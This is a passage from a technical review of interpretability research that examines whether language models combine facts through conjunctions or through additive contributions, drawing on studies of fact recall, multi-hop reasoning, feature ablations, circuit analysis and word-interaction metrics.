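The left side has to be positive because Vienna is the correct answer to both of its questions, and the right side has to be negative because Salzburg is the correct answer to both of its questions. So no additive model can answer all four questions correctly, however large its contributions are. The subject can promote both cities and the relation can promote cities in general, but neither can determine which city belongs to which event.

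This problem arises whenever two relations have the same kind of answer, as with someone's mother and sister, or a company's founder and chief executive. A model can get many such questions right by favouring the better-known fact, but a model that reliably gets both right for many subjects must let the subject and the relation interact. Chughtai and colleagues didn't test this, because their prompts never ask about two relations with the same kind of answer for the same subject. The prompts therefore cover the cases where addition works best.

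A related line of work asks whether the answer can be read from the subject's representation with a linear map. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that it can for some relations, with one map per relation:

answer = W_r s + b_r

Here s is the representation of the subject, and the matrix W_r and the constant b_r depend on the relation r. This result may sound like support for the additive account, but the formula multiplies the subject by something that depends on the relation. For two subjects and two relations, the interaction effect is

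(W_r − W_r′)(s − s′)

It is zero for all subjects only if both relations use the same matrix. If the relation doesn't change how much a subject head attends to the subject, the head uses the same matrix for both relations, because its weights are the same for every prompt.

For other relations, Hernandez and colleagues found no linear map that worked well, even though the model answered correctly. In those cases, the model must process the subject further, and nonlinearly. That processing could depend on the relation or only on the subject, so the lack of a good linear map doesn't show that the model computes a conjunction of the two.

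### Exceptions to the additive account

The subject heads, relation heads and MLP layers in Pythia-2.8B together supply about 72 percent of the answer's logit, and each seems to depend mainly on either the subject or the relation. The mixed heads, which supply most of the rest, are harder to interpret. One of them adds 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from the tokens of "Michael Jordan", and 1.03 from "plays the sport of". The second contribution seems to depend on the player as well as the relation, because the same four words strongly promote "baseball" for the baseball player Mike Trout and promote "football" most for Tom Brady.

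The relation tokens must therefore already contain information about the athlete when the head reads them. Chughtai and colleagues call this subject to relation propagation. A contribution from the relation tokens may therefore not come from the relation itself. The model could be adding the athlete's sport to a list of all sports at that position, or selecting the sport because the prompt asks for one. We can't determine which by splitting the contribution by token.

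The larger Pythia-6.9B relies on this more. One of its heads reads only from the relation tokens but promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. They expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, so their results for Pythia-2.8B may understate how much the two inputs interact in current models.

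Chughtai and colleagues also found a few heads whose attention clearly depends on an interaction between the subject and the relation. One attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or a city. The relation affects the query and the subject affects the key, as Geva and colleagues proposed. But Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all involving facts about countries, and consider this mechanism relatively unimportant in their prompts.

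There is much less evidence for units that respond to one particular subject with one particular relation. The closest example in Geva and colleagues' study is a set of about 150 heads in GPT-2 whose weights link subjects directly to answers. Such a head existed for 30 percent of the cases in which GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, and for 39 percent in GPT-J. Some of these heads contain hundreds of links, but the links don't involve the relation, so these heads fit the additive account better than a conjunctive one. Neither study searched for single neurons that need both the subject and the relation, and Chughtai and colleagues leave the role of individual neurons to future work.

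### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A prompt that requires two facts better shows how a model combines intermediate results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They drew an attribution graph using a transcoder with 30 million features and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

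In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote capitals in general ("say a capital"). The Texas and "say a capital" features then both contribute to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips these steps, so the model's answer doesn't depend entirely on the Texas features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time in the real model:

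- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened those for Texas and Austin, but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and the Austin features, but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to answer with something other than a capital.

Like other experiments that remove one input at a time, these can't distinguish an AND from a sum. In a sum, removing the Texas features would leave support for capitals in general, and removing the "say a capital" features would leave support for things connected to Texas. The missing test is to activate the Texas features in a prompt that doesn't ask for a capital and see whether the Austin features stay inactive.

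To test whether the model uses the intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, which they took from the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. The second step must be fairly general, since it can use a state that the prompt never mentions.

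The example is favourable because Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from the prompts where their method succeeded. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### The same circuit in neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using a transcoder. They kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5 percent of the total logits of the five most likely next tokens. For the Dallas prompt, this left 257 of nearly 460,000 neurons. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Claude: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

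They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The result for "state" suggests that the first step doesn't strictly need its relation. If a model retrieves many facts about Dallas as soon as it processes the name, as in the enrichment that Geva and colleagues observed, Texas will be among them even without the relation.

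A single neuron can have a large effect in the second step. Arora and colleagues tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2. On most questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron is specific to a relation but works for many states, which is the kind of reusable part that an additive model would need.

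A conjunction of Texas and "capital" would most likely be in the "say Austin" group, but that group's three neurons don't look like dedicated detectors. One is described as "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues' method could also hide a conjunction inside a neuron, because Llama's neurons multiply two values and the method gives half of the credit to each, so the product looks like two separate contributions.

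Swaps like the one from Texas to California also work on a larger scale. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) grouped the features of Gemma-2-2B automatically and tried all 2,450 swaps between the 50 US states. The model gave the intended capital in 72.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent when they changed random features. On other two-step questions, about books, companies and paintings, the success rates were 78, 42 and 19 percent.

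The 72.8 percent success rate overstates the evidence for an intermediate step. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the features for the city, the state and the capital, searched for a suitable strength, and counted a swap as a success if any combination worked. Some combinations directly strengthen the features for the capital they want the model to name, which can change the answer without a second lookup.

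### How often models combine two facts internally

A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove the model took both steps. If "Dallas" adds to the logit of "Austin" and "capital" adds to the logits of all capitals, the model can get the right answer without representing Texas. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that addition may explain how models complete prompts such as "The largest church in the world is located in the city of" in a single pass.

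In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. The best models combined the two facts about 80 percent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5 percent when it was a year. One possible reason is that a country is often among the first things a model associates with a subject, whatever the relation. A person has many important years, so the model has to use the relation to select one.

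Models find it harder to combine facts they learned recently. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned.

In other cases, the model finds the intermediate answer but doesn't use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier studies often found this. *Small models have a global workspace* describes an example using 90 two-step questions. The smallest GPT-2 got seven right, and the intermediate answer was readable from its activations for five of those, but swapping it for another never changed the final answer to match. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the swap worked for 18 of the 37 questions it got right.

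Newer and larger models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required them to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

| Model | Two facts in a row | Three facts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
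| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "17th US president", because a model can recognise such a phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson. The model would then need only one more lookup to answer the question, and the conjunction would be hidden in the step where it recognises the phrase.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, and it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-fact questions from 46 to 60 percent. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52 percent instead of 31, while Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower.

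*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 24 prompts. It estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five steps if some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question requires a model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always got it right, and Sol did so 30 percent of the time. The post describes the study as unsystematic, and suggests that Astra may benefit from running its activations through the same layers repeatedly, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers.

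Models can have difficulty combining statements from the prompt even when they don't have to recall anything. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and three such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year of birth. Guessing among the three years gives 33 percent accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text. But Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow two or three steps perfectly if the prompt repeated the question and included tables of all the facts.

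All these scores measure what models can do with questions that people wrote to test them. They don't measure how often ordinary text requires two lookups in a row, which is probably much less often than it requires one.

When a second lookup uses the result of the first, a sum may no longer be enough. At the end of the model, small amounts of support for wrong answers do little harm because the softmax favours the highest logit. There is no softmax over possible answers between two lookups, so for the question about Tesla, the first lookup may leave traces of his year of birth and other numbers alongside his age at death, 86. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) found that the middle layers represent a set of possible intermediate answers. The second lookup then has to respond to 86 and not to the other numbers. A neuron with a threshold could do this, but the threshold would turn the sum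 of the evidence from "Tesla" and "age" into an AND.

Research at Anthropic also suggests that models handle single facts and chains of facts differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies a small set of representations for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic reports that once the representation for France is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model still recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The evidence for the additive account comes almost entirely from simple facts, so the account may not extend to cases where a model must use one answer to find the next.

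## Measuring how far the effects of features and components add up

A case study can show that a model computes a particular conjunction, but not how much of the model's behaviour depends on conjunctions. To measure that, researchers switch parts of a model on and off in many combinations, over many prompts, and check how well the parts' separate effects predict their combined effects. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published the most thorough experiment of this kind on features.

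### Removing features in random combinations

Ma and colleagues studied three models. For each prompt, they took the residual stream at one layer and one token and picked the 16 most active SAE features. They removed each of these features with a 50 percent chance and kept everything else in the residual stream the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then they ran the rest of the model.

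For each subset they recorded one number, such as how strongly the model prefers the right form of a verb to the wrong one. They tried 384 subsets per prompt and used 256 of them to fit an additive formula:

prediction = c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

Each s is 1 if its feature stayed and 0 if it didn't. They tested the formula on the other 128 subsets. The SAE additivity residual of order one, or SAR₁, is the formula's mean squared error on those subsets divided by the variance of the model's responses. If the residual is 5 percent, the effects of single features explain 95 percent of the variation.

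The table gives the median residual over 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. The layers are about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" in a biography | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
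| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Naming the indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The indirect object identification (IOI) task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

For a typical prompt, single-feature effects explain between 92 and 98.5 percent of the variation. The additive formula also ranks subsets well, with an average correlation of 0.978 between its ranking and the true one. When the team used it to pick the subset with the strongest response, the chosen subset's response fell short of the strongest by 2.7 percent of the full range.

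### What the residual would be for known computations

These residuals look very small, but a conjunction doesn't produce a large one either. A pure AND of two inputs has a residual of only 1/3 when each input is present half the time. For an AND of three inputs, the outputs are seven zeros and a one, with a variance of 7/64. The best additive formula is (a + b + c − 1)/4, and its mean squared error is 1/16, so the residual is 4/7. In general, an AND of k inputs has a residual of

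1 − k/(2ᵏ − 1)

Other computations can have the same residual as an AND, or a larger one.

| Computation, with each input present half the time | Residual |
|---|---|
| Sum of any number of inputs | 0% |
| AND of two inputs | 33% |
| OR of two inputs | 33% |
| Majority vote of 15 inputs | 34% |
| AND of three inputs | 57% |
| XOR of two inputs | 100% |

An OR has the same residual as an AND because it is an AND with present and absent swapped, and here each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. If each feature were present three quarters of the time, the residual would be 14 percent for the AND and 60 percent for the OR. Ma and colleagues varied this probability, but to check their other conclusions.

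The majority vote is perhaps the more worrying case, because its residual is slightly above that of a pure AND even though no particular input or pair of inputs is necessary for a majority. A model that adds up many weak clues and then applies a soft cut-off could therefore have a substantial residual without computing any conjunction that a person would recognise.

A low residual is equally hard to interpret, because a few conjunctions add little to it when most effects are additive. Suppose that j separate pairs of the 16 features act only through an AND, which adds 1 when both features are present, and that each remaining feature adds 1 by itself. Each AND has a variance of 3/16, of which an additive fit leaves 1/16 unexplained, and each additive feature has a variance of 4/16. The residual is therefore j/(64 − 5j).

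| Features that work only in pairs | Residual |
|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 1.7% |
| 4 of 16 | 3.7% |
| 8 of 16 | 9.1% |
| 12 of 16 | 17.6% |
| 16 of 16 | 33.3% |

The medians at the main layers would fit a model in which roughly two to eight of the 16 features have no effect on their own, but they would also fit a model with no ANDs and some mild curvature. The residual therefore limits how much of the variation can come from interactions, but it is only weak evidence of how many features take part in them.

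The experiment also misses some conjunctions completely. All 16 features are at the same token, so it doesn't measure interactions between features at different tokens. It leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even if adding them would change what the active ones do. It also doesn't detect conjunctions that the model computed before the chosen layer.

### Earlier layers

The residuals are much larger when the team removes features earlier in the model. At layer 9 of Gemma and layer 8 of Llama and Mistral, the median residuals range from 11 percent, for copying in Gemma, to 32 percent, for comparing numbers in Llama. The residual for fact recall in Mistral falls from 27 percent at layer 8 to 5.5 percent at layer 24.

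Effects add up less well in early layers partly because more of the model is left to run. Removing a feature at layer 8 affects more than twenty later layers of attention and MLPs, each of which can make effects interact. Close to the output, almost no nonlinear computation remains. In Pythia-70M, which has only six layers, the residual for copying falls from 14 percent near the start to 0.07 percent at the end.

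Some tasks in Llama are exceptions to this decline. The residual for copying falls from 20 percent at layer 8 to 4.5 percent at layer 21, then rises to 26 percent at layer 27. The residuals for comparing numbers and IOI are also much higher at layer 27 than at layer 21. The main results for Llama come from layer 21, which is unusually additive, so the figures in the first table aren't averages over the whole model.

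The residuals also depend on the size of the intervention. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings, as expected, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range. Choosing more features raises the residual. In Gemma-3 1B, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 4.6 percent with six features to 8.7 percent with twenty.

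### Rotated features and pairs of features

Comparing SAE features with rotated features, which are mixtures of the 16 original contributions, tests whether the low residuals came only from the rest of the model being nearly linear. If they did, the choice of features wouldn't matter. SAE features always had the lower residual, but the gap varied widely. For pronouns in Mistral, the residual was 2.4 percent with SAE features and 14 percent with rotated ones. For comparing numbers in the same model, the residuals were 6.5 and 6.6 percent.

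Part of the gap between SAE features and random mixtures may come from how they are removed, rather than from SAE features being close to the units that the model itself adds up. Removing an SAE feature sets its strength to zero, which happens naturally in other texts. Removing a random set of mixtures leaves each original feature at some arbitrary strength. A short calculation suggests that this strength is negative about one time in six, and above its normal value about as often. Later layers may respond less additively to such unnatural combinations.

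To see what kind of interaction remains, the team added a term for every pair of features, 120 in all. This improved the ranking of subsets in all 18 settings and raised the average correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples worked less well in every setting, so the improvement doesn't come just from a more flexible formula.

Pairs account for between 60 and 90 percent of the residual in most settings, and probably for more than that in reality. A formula with 137 coefficients fits 256 data points partly by chance, which makes its predictions for new subsets worse. The effect is visible in how the remaining error shrinks with more data:

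| Subsets used for fitting | Variation that pairs leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| 160 | 3.1% |
| 192 | 1.5% |
| 224 | 1.1% |
| 256 | 0.9% |

The standard formula for this kind of error predicts that all four figures would fall to about 0.4 percent with unlimited data. Interactions among three or more features therefore seem to contribute very little at these layers. Large ANDs would produce many such interactions, so they can't account for much of the variation either.

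### Adding features instead of removing them

The results are very different when researchers steer a model, which means adding feature directions to its residual stream to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 directions, each from a different layer, that earlier work had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions with 1,024 combinations of these directions.

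The additive formula left 64 percent of the variation unexplained, and adding terms for pairs only reduced this to 39 percent. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.59, so testing each direction separately would give a poor idea of which combination works best.

This doesn't mean that steering directions interact ten times as much as the features in the first experiment. Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, so a small change in a logit can flip an answer or leave accuracy unchanged. An additive formula can't fit these jumps, even if the effects on the logits add up perfectly. The result is also unstable. A smaller run with the same 16 directions gave 78 percent. Among the exam's 14 subjects, the residual ranged from 22 percent for engineering to 92 percent for chemistry, and in five subjects, including law and physics, including pairs in the formula made its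 predictions worse.

Effects that add up in the removal experiment may not add up when features are used to control a model through steering. The removal experiment changes activations at a single layer and keeps them fairly close to normal, whereas steering pushes activations at several layers away from normal at once.

### AND, OR and additive connections in circuits

Chen and colleagues counted interactions between whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, rather than between features. They studied GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and continuing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They labeled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it by both.

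They checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring the change in the model's output. The table shows one example of each type, with the interaction effect calculated from their figures.

| Label | Effect with both connections | With only the first | With only the second | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
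| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

These examples are very clean, and the labels fit what is known about the components. In the IOI circuit, AND connections usually join heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding what followed the last time, needs both a head that detects the repetition and one that tracks the previous token. OR connections mostly come from heads that perform the same function and can replace one another.

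So the method does find real conjunctions between components. The trouble starts when we try to count them.

In circuits of 5,000 connections found by greedy search, the three types were only roughly equally common, with the largest making up 41 to 43 percent of the connections. In circuits found with learned masks, 57 to 60 percent were ADDERs and each of the other two types made up 18 to 25 percent. The model and tasks were the same, so at least one of these results must depend partly on something other than the model.

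The labeling rule partly determines how many connections of each type are found. Chen and colleagues make the noising and denoising searches keep about the same number of connections, because the labels become unreliable otherwise. If both searches keep n connections and share m of them, there are m ADDERs, n − m ANDs and n − m ORs. The numbers of ANDs and ORs must therefore be about equal, regardless of what the model computes. All three types are equally common when half of each search's connections also appear in the other's. Any random error in the searches reduces the overlap, because a shared connection that one search misses is labeled an AND or an OR instead of an ADDER.

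The search methods then add their own biases:

- A greedy search tests connections one after another and keeps every one whose effect passes a threshold. When it looks for an AND by denoising, restoring the first input changes nothing, so the search leaves that input restored and moves on. Restoring the second input now completes the AND, and the search keeps it. Noising finds both inputs, so the rule labels one of them AND and the other ADDER, although nothing here is additive.
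- Learned masks favour connections with large individual effects. If an AND with two inputs contributes 0.8 to the output, Chen and colleagues credit each input with 0.4. The mask is then more likely to drop them than an additive connection that contributes 0.8 by itself.
- Gradient methods give the inputs of an OR no credit when both are present, so noising with gradients misses both.

ADDER gates also contribute considerably more to the output than AND or OR gates, which contribute about equally. This is better evidence for additivity than gate counts, because a few strong additive connections could matter more than many weak conjunctions. But the classification rule biases this result towards additivity too, because a connection must pass two tests to count as an ADDER, and one with a large effect is more likely to pass both. A weak additive connection that narrowly fails one test is classed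 as an AND or OR, which lowers the average contribution of those gates.

The count also covers only interactions between components. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small counts as a single component, even though it has 3,072 neurons, so the totals exclude any ANDs those neurons compute from the layer's input.

### Interactions that come from backups and chains

Other studies of components also find large interactions, but many of these interactions have nothing to do with combining two pieces of information. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) examines the heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Removing the three main heads only lowers the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of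 their individual effects.

This is a large negative interaction, as in an OR, because the model has several components that can do the same job. It is strong evidence against additivity, but if an experiment reports only the size of interactions, readers could mistake it for evidence of conjunctions.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an example of the opposite sign. In several models, it separately removes the five strongest induction heads, the rest of the group they belong to, and the whole group. It measures how much of the benefit from seeing a block of random tokens a second time disappears in each case. In the four models where the five heads matter by themselves, the losses from removing the two parts add up to well over the loss from removing the whole group. This happens with an AND, because losing either input is as bad as losing both, but it also happens in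 any chain of steps, because a later head can't use information that an earlier one failed to pass on. In GPT-2 large, by contrast, removing the five heads destroys only 3.6 percent of the benefit, so other heads must be making up for them.

The evidence for single neurons is more limited. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) removes 184 pairs of the most important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, and calculates each pair's interaction over 16 prompts. The total interaction on a prompt correlates at only about 0.2 with the error left after adding up the single-neuron effects, and the paper concludes that the interactions are noise and that adding up single effects is good enough for ranking neurons. That may be right for ranking, but positive and negative interactions cancel in a total, so individual pairs could still interact strongly. The test also includes only pairs whose two neurons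 are in different layers.

This makes the score of any single component ambiguous. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the effect researchers measure by patching one component also includes its interactions with other components. In the IOI circuit, the paper found that these interactions can make a component look more important than it is, or hide it altogether.

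### Letting features multiply

An ordinary SAE can only add its features together. If a text mentions Starbucks, the SAE has to use a special feature for the company, or else features for "star" and "coffee" that look the same as they would in a text about stars and coffee. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, built a version that can also multiply features. Leaving out some details, it reconstructs the model's activation as

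b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ

Here z is the strength of a feature and d is the direction that a feature, pair or triple adds. The pair term is zero unless both features are active, so each pair is a conjunction in the reconstruction. Giving every pair its own direction would take too many parameters, so the pairs share a small set of directions, typically 64. In GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3 percent to the size of the SAE.

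If λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, only an ordinary SAE remains, so in principle adding the products shouldn't make reconstruction worse. It should make reconstruction much better if activations are full of combinations that a sum can't describe. Across four models and three ways of enforcing sparsity, the reconstruction error was higher with products in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two, and the differences were small.

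This is some evidence that sums describe activations well, but it isn't evidence that the model computes few conjunctions. When an MLP layer computes an AND, it adds the result to the residual stream, and an ordinary SAE can give that result its own feature. The sum then includes the conjunction's output but doesn't show how the model computed it.

PolySAE's main benefit is that its individual features are more informative. Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the best single feature predicts labels such as the topic of a news article or the profession in a biography, and products raised the average F1 score by about 8 points. In the paper's results for TopK, one of the three sparsity methods, this advantage often shrinks when the classifier can use more features.

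| | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, one feature | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-2 small, five features | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, one feature | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, five features | 84.6 | 77.6 |

So at least part of the information was already in the ordinary SAE, spread over several features. The classifier also uses only the features, not the products. The products seem to help by accounting for some of the variation between contexts, so that each feature can represent one thing. That is useful, but it describes the SAE and doesn't measure the language model.

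Koromilas and colleagues also looked at which pairs the products use. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs among the 10,000 most active features, 292,361 (0.6 percent) have more than a negligible weight. How often two features occur together hardly predicts this weight (correlation 0.06), so the products aren't just recording common phrases. The team had GPT-4o-mini rate how well 70,000 of the pairs match the concept that their two features suggest together, and 12 percent scored above 0.9. These ratings are based on descriptions of the features, so they can't show whether GPT-2 ever combines "star" and "coffee" to recognise the name Starbucks, even though the pair is convincing.

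An intervention could settle this, and the team ran one. They chose 27 combined concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline for "Canada" and "oil", and added the directions of the two features to GPT-2's residual stream. With PolySAE's directions, the intended word moved up in the model's ranking in 71 percent of 324 cases, and these directions did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the vector they added was dᵢ + dⱼ, the plain sum of the two single-feature directions, without the product term. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE finds better directions to add, but not whether GPT-2 responds to the two together in a way that it doesn't respond to either one alone. Testing that would require also adding each direction separately, and comparing the results with neither direction, each one alone, and both.

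## Interactions among the words of a prompt

Researchers can also look for conjunctions without examining the model's internals. They mask some of the words in a prompt, record how the model's score for a particular next token changes, and repeat this for other combinations of words. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has spent several years developing this approach.

Let v(T) be the score when the model sees only the words in the set T, with masks in place of the others. The group usually measures the score in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the token. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the interaction among the words in a set S as

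I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty set. The number of words in S, written |S|, is the order of the interaction.

As an invented example, take the prompt "Because of the heavy rain, the match was" and the next token "cancelled".

| Visible words | Score for "cancelled" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 0.7% |
| "heavy" | −4.5 | 1.1% |
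| "rain" | −2 | 12% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

The effect of "heavy" alone is −4.5 − (−5) = 0.5, and the effect of "rain" alone is 3. For the pair, the formula gives 0 − (−4.5) − (−2) + (−5) = 1.5, which is the usual interaction effect for two inputs. Adding all three effects to the starting score of −5 gives 0, the score for the full phrase. For three words, the formula subtracts the effects of all the single words and pairs.

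### Any function is a sum of ANDs

Ren and colleagues prove that these terms always add up exactly to the model's score, whichever words are visible. The theorem holds for every function of masked words, including a table of random numbers. A prompt of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, and the formula rewrites their 2ⁿ scores as 2ⁿ other numbers. We can therefore learn about a model only from the size and order of its AND terms, not from their existence. Zhang's group nevertheless treats the theorem, which it calls universal matching, as evidence that the interactions are the patterns the model uses.

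Even the size of the interaction terms can mislead. Suppose each of ten words is a clue, and the score is the square of the number of visible clues. The score for the full prompt is then the sum of ten single-word terms of 1 each and 45 pair terms of 2 each, so the pairs supply 90 of the 100 points, though no pair is special. If each word is visible half the time, the best additive formula, which has no pair terms, still explains 96 percent of the variation in the score.

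Written only with AND terms, an OR of ten words becomes 1,023 terms, one for every non-empty combination of the words, and each has a size of 1. Zhang's group therefore usually fits OR terms alongside the AND terms.

### How many interactions a prompt has

The group's more informative claim is that only a few interactions are large. Ren and colleagues call an interaction salient if it is more than 5 percent as strong as the strongest one. They prove that few interactions are salient when three conditions hold: the model has no interactions above a certain order, its average score rises as more of the input becomes visible, and that average doesn't fall too steeply as more of the input is masked.

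The first condition assumes part of what we want to find out. To support this condition, Ren and colleagues measured interactions in OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Interactions among many words were usually close to zero.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) made the most recent count in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. They tested 16 models, including Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, on 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. Each prompt was the beginning of a sentence, but they don't report how long the prompts were. They picked ten words at random from each prompt, excluding words with little meaning such as articles and prepositions, and ran each model with every combination of those words masked, 1,024 in all.

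The prompts studied typically had 50 to 150 salient interactions each. In one example, the interaction between "strong" and "spatial" adds 0.87 to the log-odds of "variation", which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. In another, the interaction between "virtually" and "virginia" adds 0.19 to the log-odds of the token "min", which is harder to explain.

Ten words allow 2,046 AND and OR terms, so 50 to 150 salient terms is a small share, though still a lot for ten words. At most 20 of the salient terms can involve only one word, so a typical prompt has at least 30 that involve two or more. Most of these are weak, because strength drops steeply after the first few terms.

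The method itself also produces some of the sparsity. With both ANDs and ORs, there are about twice as many terms as scores, so many sets of terms fit equally well. The researchers choose the set with the smallest total strength, which tends to push most terms to zero.

In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) fitted interactions to the same BERT model on the same sentence twice, from different starting points. The 100 strongest interactions of each type overlapped by only 21 percent between the two fits. We therefore can't tell from one such fit which words the model combines, although the total strength of the interactions may be more reliable.

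### Which interactions models share

If several models combine the same words, the combination is less likely to be an accident of the fit. Lou and colleagues count an interaction as shared if two models have it with the same sign. They found 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 that only one of the models had. If each model's 80 salient interactions were chosen at random, one or two would match, so 2 shared interactions could easily be chance, but 22 are far more than chance would produce.

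Interactions that two models share are stronger on average than those they don't, and they mostly raise the score, while the unshared ones largely cancel out. Among the newer models, shared interactions supplied 61 to 77 percent of the score after positive and negative terms cancelled. But these percentages include the effects of single words, which two models are especially likely to have in common, so they don't measure how much of the score comes from shared conjunctions.

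Lou and colleagues suggest that the unshared interactions are mostly noise specific to one model. Some could instead come from the fitting. Two different models share at most about a quarter of their interactions, hardly more than Chen, Lou and colleagues found shared between two fits to a single model.

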